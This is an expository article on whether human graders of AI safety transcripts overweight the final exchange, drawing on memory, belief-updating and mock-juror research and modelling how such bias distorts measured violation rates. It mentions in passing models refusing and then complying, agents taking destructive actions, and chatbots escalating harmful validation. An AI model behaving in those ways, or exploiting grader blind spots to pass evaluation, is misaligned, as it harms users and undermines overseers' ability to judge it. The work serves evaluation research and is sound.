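# Recency effects in human grading of AI safety transcripts

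## Grading a transcript, and what a recency effect would be

Developers and outside evaluators test AI systems for safety partly by reading transcripts. A transcript is the written record, in order, of a conversation with an AI system or of an agent's actions and their results. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and chooses its own next step.) A grader is a person who reads a transcript and scores it against a written safety policy. The score is often a single verdict of pass or fail on the whole transcript. The share of transcripts that fail is the model's violation rate, which people use to compare models.

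A transcript is a series of exchanges, each made up of a message to the model and its reply, or an agent action and its result. A turn is a single message, so an exchange in a conversation has two turns. The grader usually reads the exchanges in order and reaches the last one just before deciding on a grade.

Psychologists have known for decades that an item's place in a sequence affects how people remember and judge it. A recency effect occurs when items near the end influence memory or judgement more than the same items would earlier, while a primacy effect favours items near the start. If graders show a recency effect, they give a violation in the final exchange more weight than an identical one in the middle, so a model's measured violation rate depends partly on when it misbehaves.

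### From opening a transcript to entering a verdict

Grading tasks vary considerably in length, which probably matters more than any other feature. Ivry and Watanabe (2026) used a short task in *LALM-as-a-Judge*. Five raters received both audio and text for 160 spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns and labeled each dialogue safe or unsafe. Each unsafe dialogue contained exactly one unsafe turn. Raters could replay clips and move back and forth between dialogues. The written instructions said that they "must consider all turns (not only the last turn)", which suggests the designers thought some raters might give too much weight to the ending.

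In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians graded 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user, with three clinicians on each conversation. The researchers capped the conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words and ended each one on a chatbot reply, so that the chatbot could respond to a risk the user disclosed late. Each clinician graded 10 to 20 conversations at a time, without knowing which chatbot had produced them, and filled in a 30-item safety form for each conversation. The items fed into five ratings, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human help. Agreement between clinicians was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

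Agent transcripts can be far too long to read the way people read a 20-turn chat. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe a run in which an agent tried to produce a machine-learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, and the whole run came to about 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, accept that reading every transcript in a large collection is impractical. They suggest reading some in full and only the start and end of others. They offer this as a way to explore data, not to reach verdicts, but a grader short of time could easily use it for grading too, and would then give the middle of the transcript no weight.

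In most of these jobs the text stays available, so the grader does not have to rely on memory alone, unlike a participant in a memory experiment, where the list disappears. But the grader may not go back to the text. Rereading a 10-turn dialogue takes a minute or two, while connecting two events several hundred tool calls apart takes skill and time, and Pilditch and colleagues count that human attention among the scarce resources in evaluation.

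Some evaluators spare human reviewers from reading a long transcript by showing them only part of it. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, a reviewer sees only the disputed segment of a run, along with the relevant policy, the state of the environment before and after, and the labels given by automated judges (models that grade transcripts). This leaves the reviewer little opportunity to overweight the end of the run, but the automated labels may sway their judgment.

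The remaining parts of the grading task are the policy and the scale. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot evaluation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST (2025) counts both releasing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as guardrail violations, so a model can fail by refusing a harmless request. Annotators could answer yes, no or "unable to determine", and they chose the last option in 111 of their 741 answers to the violation question. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, by Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), describes similar work in which five people looked for flaws in tests rather than unsafe conduct. Their scale ran from 0 (no evidence of a violation) to 3 (a violation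 that changes the test's result), and for some analyses scores of 2 and above counted as a flag.

What a recency effect would look like depends on the grading scale. A vivid ending might move the score from 4 to 5 out of 10 in many transcripts. On a pass/fail scale, the same shift would show up only in transcripts near the threshold, where it would reverse the result.

### Position weight

Position weight is how much the score of an exchange at a given place changes the overall score or verdict, with content held constant. For numerical scores it has a simple form. Write s₁ to sₙ for the scores of the n exchanges and suppose the overall score is

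S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each w is the weight of one position. If the weights are equal, position has no effect, and a recency effect makes the later weights larger. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) estimated such weights for chatbot quality. People chatted with a bot, marked each of its six replies, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers then regressed the final rating on the six marks.

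A verdict needs a slightly different definition, because it has only two values. Take a transcript with a violation at exchange k, and a twin in which a safe reply stands at that place. The weight of position k is the difference in how often graders fail the two:

W(k) = P(fail, violation at k) − P(fail, safe reply at k)

where P is the proportion of graders who fail the transcript. If 90% of graders fail the first version and 10% fail the twin, the weight is 0.8.

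Holding content constant is the hard part, because a reply at exchange 9 answers the message before it, and moving it to exchange 2 may make it nonsensical or change how serious it is. Comparing transcripts that already contain early violations with others that contain late ones does not solve this, since the violations themselves may differ.

The definition also does not specify a cause. A grader may have skimmed the middle of the transcript, read it and forgotten it, or remembered it and decided that a good ending made up for it. All three reduce the weight of earlier exchanges, but they call for different remedies.

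Graders work through queues, and an effect of the order of transcripts is easy to confuse with an effect of order within a transcript. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined three crowdsourced datasets and found that the previous item could raise or lower the next score. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, likewise found that annotators' judgements changed with the order in which they saw items. One annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed less subjective and got lower scores.

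This is carry-over, in which one transcript affects how the next is graded. A shocking transcript may make the next one look mild, but that doesn't give the next transcript's last exchange more weight than its third. The usual remedy is to randomise the order in which samples are viewed, as Dubois and colleagues advise researchers to do when checking their own automated graders. Shuffling spreads carry-over across the models under test, but it doesn't remove a recency effect within a transcript, because the exchanges stay in the same order.

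### Extra weight and dominance

Three claims about the last exchange need to be kept separate, because evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another. The most modest claim is that position has no effect, so graders catch a violation equally often wherever it occurs. The claim of extra weight is that graders catch a violation more often, or treat it more severely, when it comes last. The much stronger claim of dominance is that the last exchange decides the verdict, so changing it alone usually flips the verdict between pass and fail, whatever came before.

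The last exchange can dominate a grader's verdict without a recency effect. If someone replaces the final reply in a transcript with no violations with a harmful one, nearly every grader will fail the transcript. That is the correct verdict, and the same graders would have failed the transcript for a harmful reply at exchange 2.

Changing the ending is most informative when the transcript also contains an earlier violation. Suppose a policy forbids dangerous instructions anywhere in a transcript, and a model gives them at exchanges 3 and 10. If a researcher replaces the reply at exchange 10 with a polite, harmless one, the transcript should still fail because of exchange 3. If most graders pass it, the ending usually determines the verdict. If a quarter pass it, the ending has extra weight, but the earlier violation still determines the verdict most of the time.

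Extra weight on later exchanges would bias a violation rate by an amount that evaluators could estimate and perhaps correct. Dominance by a single exchange would be worse, because a verdict on a 40-exchange transcript would then effectively be a verdict on that one exchange. A finding that later exchanges have larger weights is far from enough to show dominance.

### What the scoring rule asks for

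Whether giving later exchanges extra weight is a mistake depends on the rule graders are supposed to apply, and several rules are reasonable. Under the any-violation rule, a transcript fails if any exchange breaks the safety policy, wherever it occurs. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, used roughly this rule in its human check, in which annotators labelled 160 four-turn agent runs safe or unsafe according to whether the agent respected its boundaries throughout.

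An evaluator could instead average the scores of all the exchanges, or use the severity of the worst exchange as the overall score. Ivry and Watanabe told their raters to set severity by the most severe content anywhere in the dialogue, and Bentley and colleagues based each of their five ratings on the most severe item on the form. An evaluator could also give credit when the model identifies and corrects its own mistake.

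The table applies these rules to three invented transcripts of ten exchanges each. Every transcript contains one serious violation, scored 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the other exchanges score 0. The correction rule in the example halves the severity of a violation that the model withdraws.

| Rule | Violation at exchange 3, never withdrawn | Violation at exchange 3, withdrawn at exchange 4 | Violation at exchange 10 |
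|---|---|---|---|
| Any-violation | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Average severity | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Worst-case severity | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Credit for correction | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |

Under the any-violation, average and worst-case rules, the order of the exchange scores doesn't affect the result, so a grader who applies one of these rules but treats the first and last columns differently has made an error. The correction rule does depend on order, because a repair has to come after the damage. But it gives weight only to later exchanges that make a repair, not to later exchanges in general, and the first and last columns still match.

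The average is a poor choice for safety because a model could improve its score by chatting harmlessly for longer. In a 30-exchange transcript, the same violation scores 0.1 rather than 0.3. Worst-case severity avoids this problem and keeps more information than pass or fail. But it requires the grader to find the worst exchange and judge the transcript by that alone, which may not come naturally. In research on remembered experiences, people's ratings follow both the most intense moment and the last one, a pattern known as the peak-end rule.

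A grader may not know which rule applies, since an instruction such as "Is this conversation safe?" fits all of them. One grader may pass a transcript because the model apologised at the end, while another fails it because the apology came after the harm. They disagree about the rule, even if both remember the whole transcript. Graders can also disagree when the rule is clear. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the two annotators assigned to each run gave different labels to 32 of the 160 runs, although each run was only four turns long. Before a pattern in the verdicts can be attributed to recency, the graders need a written rule, and the evaluator needs to know roughly how much they disagree for other reasons.

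### When the end deserves the weight

There are also cases in which a careful grader should attend most to the ending, or at least will appear to.

Someone trying to break a model's safeguards may stop as soon as an attempt works. The violation is then in the last exchange of every failed transcript, and the last exchange predicts the verdict perfectly. A regression on these data would put all the weight on the last exchange even if the graders made no mistakes. A grader who knows that testing stopped at the first success is also right to look most closely at the end. But NIST asked its testers how many attacks they had tried and how many had succeeded, so a session there did not have to stop at the first success. An evaluator needs to know the stopping rule before using existing verdicts to learn how much weight graders give each position. A grader who learned to focus on the end from transcripts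 that stop at the first violation may do the same with transcripts that continue past it, and so miss earlier violations.

Harm can also build up over a long dialogue. Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argues that psychological risk from chatbots often accumulates this way, with no single tipping point. A chatbot might validate an odd belief mildly at first, then more firmly, and finally encourage the user to act on it. None of the early replies breaks the policy when read alone, but the last one does. The last reply therefore deserves heavy weight, although the grader has to read the rest to see why it is so bad. Morrin draws nearly the opposite lesson and objects to tests that score only the final reply, because they miss when the trouble began and how it grew. The two positions are compatible, since the last reply may settle whether the transcript fails and still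 be a poor guide to what went wrong.

Correction is the most contestable case. An agent that deletes a folder, notices, and restores it from a backup has left its user roughly where they started, and Pilditch and colleagues complain that a final score hides this sort of recovery. A chatbot that gives a wrong dose and corrects it in the next reply has probably prevented harm too. One that prints instructions for a weapon and then says it should not have done so has not prevented any harm, because the user still has the instructions. A rule that credits correction must therefore require the model to withdraw or repair the particular harm while doing so still helps. Otherwise, graders may give credit for a pleasant ending. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request at exchange 10 has not corrected its compliance with a similar one at exchange 4.

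Models sometimes do the reverse, refusing at first and complying later, so Dubois and colleagues decided not to let their automated refusal detector stop at the first refusal. If the request was dangerous, the late compliance is the violation, and a grader who stopped reading after a firm early refusal would miss it.

Some tests are designed to exclude the earlier part of a transcript from the score. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes an existing transcript, cuts it at some point and has a model continue from there. One of its automated judges reads the full transcript but scores only the actions after the cut, so that the score does not include misconduct already in the source. A human grader doing the same job would err by giving any weight to the exchanges before the cut.

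### Two models that violate equally often

An invented example shows how giving extra weight to the last exchange could affect a comparison between two models. Under the any-violation rule, both models have a true violation rate of 20%, but Model A violates the policy only in the last exchange and Model B only in earlier ones. Suppose graders catch 95% of violations in the last exchange and 75% of the others, and never fail a clean transcript.

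Out of 1,000 transcripts from each model, 200 contain a violation. Graders catch 190 of Model A's and 150 of Model B's. The measured rates are

Model A: 0.20 × 0.95 = 19%
Model B: 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%

Model B looks safer by four percentage points, but the whole gap comes from the graders. Collecting more transcripts makes the gap easier to mistake for a real difference between the models. With 200 transcripts per model, four points is about one standard error, and most analysts would disregard it. With 1,000, it is about 2.4 standard errors, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and someone may then publish a ranking that has no basis.

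Graders can even rank the models in the wrong order. If Model B really violated the policy in 24% of transcripts, graders would record 18%, still below the 19% they record for Model A, whose true rate is 20%. Model B's true rate would have to exceed 25% before it looked worse than Model A. False alarms would not close the gap if they were equally common for both models. If both models had a true rate of 20% and graders also failed 15% of clean transcripts, the measured rates would rise to 31% for Model A and 27% for Model B, still four points apart.

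All of this can happen when graders give the ending only some extra weight. Graders in the example still catch three out of four early violations, so the ending does not dominate their grades. If it did, and they caught only 30% of the early violations, Model B would score 6%.

The catch rates of 95% and 75% are assumptions, and a gap that wide looks unlikely for short material. Ivry and Watanabe's raters caught 97.2% of the unsafe dialogues but also marked 15.3% of the safe ones as unsafe. If the unsafe turns were spread evenly over dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, roughly four-fifths of them came before the last turn. Even if all the violations the raters missed were among these earlier ones, they still caught about 97% of the earlier violations. But the dialogues were short and the raters had instructions to consider every turn, so the result is weak evidence about how a grader would handle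 several hundred agent actions.

For longer transcripts, evaluators tend to plan with one catch rate for all violations. Mohl and colleagues assumed that human graders find 80% of them, and calculated that about 75 transcripts with no violation found would be enough to rule out a true rate of 5% or more. At a true rate of 5%, the chance that a grader finds a violation in any one transcript is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, and the chance of finding none in 75 is 0.96⁷⁵, just under 5%. If graders caught only half of the violations that occur before the end, and a model's violations all occurred there, the same assurance would take about 120 transcripts. An evaluator who stopped at 75 would have roughly a 15% chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 5%.

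## What memory experiments and models of belief updating predict

The suspicion that graders miss early violations comes from two lines of psychology research that are easily confused. One measures what people can remember of a sequence after it ends, and the other measures how their opinions change as evidence arrives. Both give some reason to expect recency effects in short conversations, but their predictions differ for long ones.

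### Recalling a list of words

Bennet Murdock ran the classic memory experiment in 1962. According to Simply Psychology's *Serial Position Effect (Glanzer & Cunitz, 1966)*, Murdock tested 103 psychology students on free recall, in which people hear a list of unrelated words and then write down as many as they can, in any order. Three groups heard lists of 10, 15 or 20 words at two seconds a word, and three others heard 20, 30 or 40 words at one second a word.

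The curve of recall against position had the same shape in every group. Recall fell steeply over the first three or four words, stayed flat through the middle, and rose again over roughly the last eight. Students recalled the last word nearly every time, and a word from the middle of a 40-word list perhaps one time in five. In longer lists, the flat middle was longer and the end of the curve was about the same.

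Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz (1966) suspected that better recall of the first words in a list and better recall of the last words had different causes, and tried to change one without changing the other. Their subjects were US Army enlisted men. In the first experiment, with 20-word lists, a slower pace improved recall of the early and middle words but hardly improved recall of the last few. In the second, with 15-word lists, the men waited 0, 10 or 30 seconds before recalling the words, and counted aloud during the wait to keep from repeating the words to themselves. Ten seconds of counting removed much of the recency effect and thirty seconds removed all of it, but the early words kept their advantage. *The Primacy Effect in Short Term Memory*, a 1971 follow-up, found that list length and the meaningfulness of the words changed recall of the early part of the list, while delay changed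 only recall of the end.

Rehearsal seems to explain much of this. In *Rehearsal Processes in Free Recall*, people were taped as they rehearsed words aloud. They repeated early words more than later ones, and the more often they repeated a word, the more likely they were to recall it. They also recalled whatever they had been repeating just before the test. The usual account is that the last few words are in a short-term store, which is emptied by half a minute of other mental work, while early words have had time to reach a longer-lasting store.

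People can even remember the last words of a list less well than the rest when they are tested again later. Craik, Gardiner and Watkins (1970), in *Further Evidence for a Negative Recency Effect in Free Recall*, followed up an earlier finding that people recall the final words least well in a second recall session. In two further experiments, of the words people had recalled the first time, those from near the end of the list were harder to recognise later.

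If thirty seconds of other mental work always removed recency effects in memory, they would be a minor worry for safety grading. The clinicians in Bentley and colleagues' study filled in a 30-item form for each conversation, and by the last item they had done far more than thirty seconds of such work.

Robert Bjork and William Whitten (1974) found a recency effect even when a distracting task should have emptied the short-term store. They put the task before and after every item, including the last, and people still recalled the final items best. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch (1977) found a similar effect over months when they asked rugby players to name the teams they had played that season. The players remembered recent opponents better, and the number of games since a match predicted forgetting better than the time that had passed.

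One explanation is that recency depends on the ratio between how long ago an item came and how long ago its neighbours came. Suppose a grader spends 20 seconds on each exchange and decides 20 seconds after finishing the last one. The last exchange is then 20 seconds old and the one before it is twice as old, at 40 seconds. The 30th and 31st exchanges from the end are 600 and 620 seconds old, so their ages are almost equal. If the grader takes an hour's break before deciding, the ages of the last two exchanges are also almost equal, and the advantage of the final one should mostly disappear. Conditions favour recency most when the grader enters a verdict immediately after reading. Smith and colleagues, in their review of what psychology predicts for people who rate chatbots, cite a 1959 experiment by Norman Miller and Donald Campbell for a similar rule about judgements, that recency is more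 prominent when people judge without delay.

### What changes when the text stays on the screen

A grader who can scroll back has a much easier memory task than someone recalling a list, who has to produce the words. The grader only has to remember that something near the start looked wrong, and then check it. This is easier still when the violation is blatant, since people remember an item better when it differs sharply from its neighbours, as Hedwig von Restorff showed with lists in 1933. A page of instructions for making a nerve agent, in the middle of a conversation about homework, will be easier to remember than a word in the middle of a list of forty.

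The list experiments are a better guide to violations that look harmless when they happen. Suppose an agent opens a file of customer records at step 40, which its task seems to allow, and posts a summary to a public page at step 300. If the summary contains a few of those records, only a grader who remembers step 40 can recognize the violation. A grader who has forgotten it has no reason to scroll back, even though the text is still available.

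Early exchanges in a transcript also lack an advantage that early words in a list have. People trying to learn a list repeat its first words over and over, but graders don't usually rehearse early exchanges while reading later ones. The exception is a grader who notices something suspicious early on and keeps it in mind while reading the rest, which amounts to rehearsing it. Based on memory alone, we would therefore expect graders to remember most obvious early violations when they reach a verdict, but often to forget subtle ones.

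### Opinions formed while reading

All this assumes that graders base their verdicts on what they remember at the end, which may not be true. Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park (1986) distinguished two ways of forming an opinion. In a memory-based judgement, people take in information without expecting a question about it, so when the question comes, they have to build an answer from what they can retrieve. In an on-line judgement, people know the question beforehand, form an opinion as they go and later report that opinion.

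When Hastie and Park asked people an unexpected question, such as how well a man whose conversation they had just heard would suit a certain job, those who remembered more of the favourable facts gave more favourable answers. When people knew the question in advance, the link between recall and judgement was usually weak or missing. Norman Anderson and Stephen Hubert had found a similar mismatch in 1963, when they asked people for their impressions of a person described by a list of adjectives. People recalled the last adjectives best, but those adjectives did not have a correspondingly large influence on their impressions.

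A grader nearly always knows the question before reading the transcript, so the verdict should be largely an on-line judgement, meaning one formed during reading. A grader may decide to fail a transcript on reading exchange 3, completely forget that exchange, and still fail the transcript because of it. The recall curve is then a poor guide to how much each position affects the verdict.

How far this holds depends on how specific the question is. A grader can keep "does it ever give dangerous instructions?" in mind throughout a transcript, but nobody can do that with thirty questions. When graders reach an item they weren't thinking about while reading, they have to answer it from memory or reread. One form can therefore mix judgements made while reading with judgements made from memory, with recency in memory affecting some items and not others.

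Most of the evidence that on-line judgements are independent of memory comes from asking people to recall the original material. *Does Memory Affect Judgment?* (Moser, 1992) compared that method with a measure in which people generated the contents of memory themselves, which came closer to what they had in mind when they judged. The self-generated measure showed a relationship between memory and judgement and the recall measure did not, so some judgements that look on-line may depend on memory.

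### Anderson's averaging model

If opinions form during reading, the next thing to know is how each exchange changes them. Anderson's answer was that people average. In the averaging model a judgement J after n items is

J = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

where each s is the value of an item, each w is its weight, and s₀ and w₀ stand for the impression the person had before starting. Because the weights in the denominator grow with every item, a mildly good item can lower an excellent impression. By the same arithmetic, harmless exchanges dilute a violation in the grader's mind, just as they do when an evaluator averages severity scores.

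Order affects the final figure only when an item's weight depends on its position. Anderson explained primacy in impressions of people by falling attention, which gives later adjectives less weight. In the 1963 experiment, asking people to recall the adjectives as well as judge the person kept their attention up, and the primacy effect shrank or turned into recency.

Recency can also come from the way people keep a running average. After each item, the new average is the old one plus a fraction of the difference:

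Jₖ = Jₖ₋₁ + w(sₖ − Jₖ₋₁)

To give all items equal weight, the fraction w has to shrink as the list grows, so that the fortieth exchange moves the average only a fortieth of the way toward its own value. This adjustment is hard to make by feel. A grader who always moves a fifth of the way gives the last exchange a weight of 0.2 and an exchange ten places earlier a weight of 0.2 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.02. The last exchange counts about nine times as much, even though the grader has forgotten nothing and paid full attention throughout.

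### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992) built on this idea in the belief-adjustment model, the best-known attempt to work out when recency should appear and when primacy should. Let Sₖ be the strength of a belief after k items, from 0 to 1. For a grader it could be the belief that the transcript deserves a pass. The general form is

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

Here xₖ is the kth item, s(xₖ) is the judge's assessment of it, R is the reference point the judge compares that assessment with, and wₖ is how strongly the comparison moves the belief. S₀ is the belief before any evidence.

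The choice of R separates two kinds of task. In an estimation task, the judge asks what level each item implies on the 0 to 1 scale and compares it with the current belief, so R = Sₖ₋₁ and the formula becomes a running average like Anderson's. In an evaluation task, the judge asks whether the item counts for or against a claim. Then s(xₖ) runs from −1 to +1, R is 0, and the formula becomes

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖs(xₖ)

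Checking exchanges against a safety policy looks more like evaluation.

The weight wₖ depends on the current belief. It is αSₖ₋₁ for negative evidence and β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for positive evidence, where α and β run from 0 to 1 and measure the judge's sensitivity to each kind. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes this as a contrast or surprise effect, in which a stronger belief loses more to negative evidence and gains less from positive evidence. A violation should therefore lower a grader's opinion of a model more if the model had seemed faultless than if the grader already distrusted it.

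The last part of the model concerns when people respond. In a step-by-step response, the judge gives an overall opinion after every item, and the formula applies item by item. In an end-of-sequence response, the judge gives one opinion after the last item. Hogarth and Einhorn thought that with a few simple items, people anchor on the earliest evidence and then make a single adjustment for all the rest, which favours primacy. They thought complex items are too much work to combine at the end, so people update privately after each one, which produces recency.

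Length pulls the other way. Over a long series people tire or become settled in their opinion, so α and β fall and later items move them less. Hogarth and Einhorn's review of earlier experiments counted up to 12 items as a short series and 17 or more as a long one. These are their predictions for a mix of positive and negative evidence:

| Items and response | Short series | Long series |
|---|---|---|
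| Simple, step-by-step | Recency | Push towards primacy |
| Simple, end-of-sequence | Primacy | Push towards primacy |
| Complex, step-by-step | Recency | Push towards primacy |
| Complex, end-of-sequence | Recency | Push towards primacy |

### One violation and one good reply

Take the evaluation form with full sensitivity, so that α and β are both 1. The weight is then Sₖ₋₁ for negative evidence and 1 − Sₖ₋₁ for positive evidence. A grader starts undecided at 0.5 and reads a violation worth −0.6, followed by a good reply worth +0.6:

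After the violation: 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.20
After the good reply: 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68

In the reverse order:

After the good reply: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80
After the violation: 0.80 + 0.80 × (−0.6) = 0.32

If the grader passes anything above 0.5, the first transcript passes and the second fails, even though they contain the same two items. A grader who followed Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability) and treated the two items as equally strong evidence in opposite directions would finish at 0.5 both times.

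If the negative item has strength n and the positive one strength p, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by np, whatever the starting belief. Here the gap is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. With two weak items of 0.2, it would be only 0.04. If the grader is less sensitive, the gap is αβnp, so a grader whose α and β are both 0.5 would show a quarter of the effect. The opposite verdicts also depend on the two items being equally strong. If the good reply were worth only +0.3, the belief would finish at 0.44 with the violation first and 0.26 with it last, and both transcripts would fail.

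A real transcript is more likely to have one violation among many unremarkable exchanges. Suppose the grader treats each ordinary, harmless exchange as slight evidence of good behaviour, worth +0.1, and the transcript has nine of these and one violation worth −0.6. The final belief then depends on where the violation stands:

| Position of the violation | Final belief that the transcript deserves a pass | Verdict |
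|---|---|---|
| Exchange 1 | 0.69 | Pass |
| Exchange 3 | 0.64 | Pass |
| Exchange 6 | 0.53 | Pass |
| Exchange 7 | 0.49 | Fail |
| Exchange 10 | 0.32 | Fail |

The transcript fails if the violation occurs in the last four exchanges, but passes if the same violation occurs in the first six. The grader remembers every exchange but lets later good behaviour make up for earlier bad behaviour.

Under the any-violation rule, though, a harmless exchange is not evidence and should be worth 0. Then only violations can change the belief, and all of them lower it. The model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points one way, because each negative item of strength n multiplies the belief by 1 − n, and the product is the same in any order. In the ten-exchange example, the grader would finish at 0.20 wherever the violation occurred, and would always fail the transcript.

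So the model's prediction for these graders depends on whether they give credit for harmless exchanges despite the rule against it, which a psychologist could measure. They probably give some, because an articulate refusal or a sincere-sounding apology looks like evidence of the system's character, and people find it hard to set such evidence aside when asked to judge only conduct.

### Which prediction applies to a long transcript

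A ten-exchange conversation with one verdict at the end is a short series of complex items with an end-of-sequence response, for which the model predicts recency. A run of several hundred agent actions is just as complex but far longer. Its complexity should make the grader update after each action, which favours recency, but its length should make the grader less sensitive to new evidence as the run goes on, which favours primacy. The entry in the table is therefore a push towards primacy, not a firm prediction of it. The model does not specify how fast sensitivity (α and β) falls, so the decline might weaken the recency effect, cancel it or reverse it.

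It is also unclear what counts as an item. Few people would form an opinion on each of 554 tool calls. A grader might instead see the run as five episodes (reading the task, gathering data, running experiments, fixing errors, writing up). That would make it a short series, for which the prediction is again recency. Two graders who divide the same transcript differently could therefore have opposite biases.

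The argument for expecting a primacy effect depends on attention declining as the reader goes on, which is more plausible for a student rating adjectives than for a grader whose job is to find violations. The grader may stay alert while looking for the first clear violation, or may skim the last third of a dull transcript.

### Tests of the model

The prediction about mixed evidence has held up fairly well. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency when the items disagreed, and more when their values were further apart, as the product np implies. Recency remained even after training intended to help participants understand the task. For evaluators, this suggests that explaining the job more clearly won't be enough to prevent recency.

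Pinsker's experiments count against the model's prediction for long series. Nonprofessional investors received company information in series of up to 40 cues, long enough for the model to predict a push towards primacy, but they showed recency in every condition of every experiment. In the 40-cue experiments, the effect was larger when people saw the cues one at a time than when they saw them together. Pinsker also reports evidence that such investors can actively seek out information, which would stop their attention from fading. Safety graders are arguably more like these investors than like passive listeners. If so, the push towards primacy may be weak, and graders may show recency even on long transcripts. But the findings may not apply to such transcripts, because a cue about a company is much shorter than most exchanges with a chatbot and a long agent run has many more than 40 steps.

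Other work suggests that the meaning of the last item matters as much as its position. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, by Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, describes experiments testing the prediction that the same disconfirming evidence has more impact when the current belief is stronger. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman found that experienced US Army officers who operate Patriot air defence missiles could reach different conclusions from the same information when its order changed. They showed primacy when they could explain the latest item away and recency when they could not.

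Graders can explain away some late violations more easily than others. After thirty careful exchanges, a grader might attribute one reckless command to a glitch or an ambiguous instruction and keep the good impression formed earlier. A reply that contains a working recipe for a poison can't be reinterpreted this way. On this account, the weight graders give the last exchange depends on how ambiguous the violation is, so a study that used only blatant violations would overstate recency for ambiguous ones.

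The meta-analysis in *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, concludes that the evidence undermines key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. It finds that order effects probably do depend on the volume and type of information, how much people rely on recall, and whether they are accountable for their judgements. It also finds no compelling evidence that order effects differ between intelligence analysts and other people, which makes it a little safer to apply results from one occupation to another.

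### When someone asks for the opinion

Response mode is the part of the model most relevant to designing a grading form. Qiao and Lagnado tested it with a criminal case in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025). They gave 159 people a summary of a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose convictions for killing her two baby sons were overturned on appeal, along with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. About half the participants saw the prosecution's evidence last, and the others saw the defence's last. To vary the response mode, the researchers had one group give a probability of guilt and a verdict after every piece of evidence, and the other only after each set of four.

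In the step-by-step group, the final probability of guilt averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and verdicts shifted in the same direction. In the group that answered at the end, order had no significant effect on either measure. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency in both groups, since eight pieces of legal evidence make a short but complex series. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who answered at the end fitted the evidence into one coherent story, though they acknowledge that the case may not have been complex enough to make people update piece by piece.

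A second study, with 93 participants in the analysis, used step-by-step responses for the first set of evidence and a single response for the second. The order effect was again not significant. Answering step by step early on was evidently not enough to produce a large recency effect, which appeared only when people also judged the final set step by step.

Neither study shows that order has no effect when people answer at the end. In the second, the average probability of guilt was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, a difference of about 5 points in the direction of recency. The test statistics imply a similar-sized difference in the end-of-sequence group of the first study, and a true difference of 15 points would be compatible with the data from either study. The first study does support the claim that the effect of order depended on response mode, since that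 interaction was statistically significant.

In the step-by-step group, Qiao and Lagnado also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, then used the answers to calculate what each person should believe next under Bayes' rule. The participants' actual beliefs did not differ significantly from those predictions at any stage. But Bayes' rule gives the same final answer in any order, provided each piece of evidence keeps the same strength. So either small departures at each step added up to a large one, or people judged the same evidence to be stronger or weaker depending on what they had already seen. The second possibility would matter for safety grading because recency could then affect how severe a grader judges each exchange to be, before the grader combines those judgments.

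Economists have reached a partly similar view of how people handle a sequence. Sarnoff concludes from an experiment on beliefs that participants process signals in aggregate, which fits judging the whole sequence better than updating after each signal. The timing of the question seems to affect language models differently. Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths found in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that many models diverge from the human pattern.

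The practical risk is in asking human graders to update their verdict on the whole transcript after every exchange, which is what a step-by-step response means in these experiments. Judging whether each exchange breaks the policy on its own is a different task, which neither of Qiao and Lagnado's studies tested.

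## Experiments with mock jurors and auditors

Grading resembles the work of jurors and auditors more than it resembles recalling a list of words. Jurors and auditors take in a long body of evidence, know beforehand what question they will have to answer, and then commit to a conclusion. Psychologists have tested mock jurors (people who play jurors in an experiment) for order effects since at least the 1950s. Most of these experiments find recency, some find primacy, and a few find no order effect.

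### A week between the two sides

Norman Miller and Donald Campbell's 1959 experiment is the most useful one on timing. As LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects* describes it, they edited the court transcripts of a suit for damages over a defective vaporizer. They put everything that supported the plaintiff into one long block and everything that supported the other side into another. People heard both blocks, and the delays between them and before the judgement varied:

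| Delay between the blocks | Delay before the judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | No order effect |
| None | One week | Primacy |
| One week | None | Recency |

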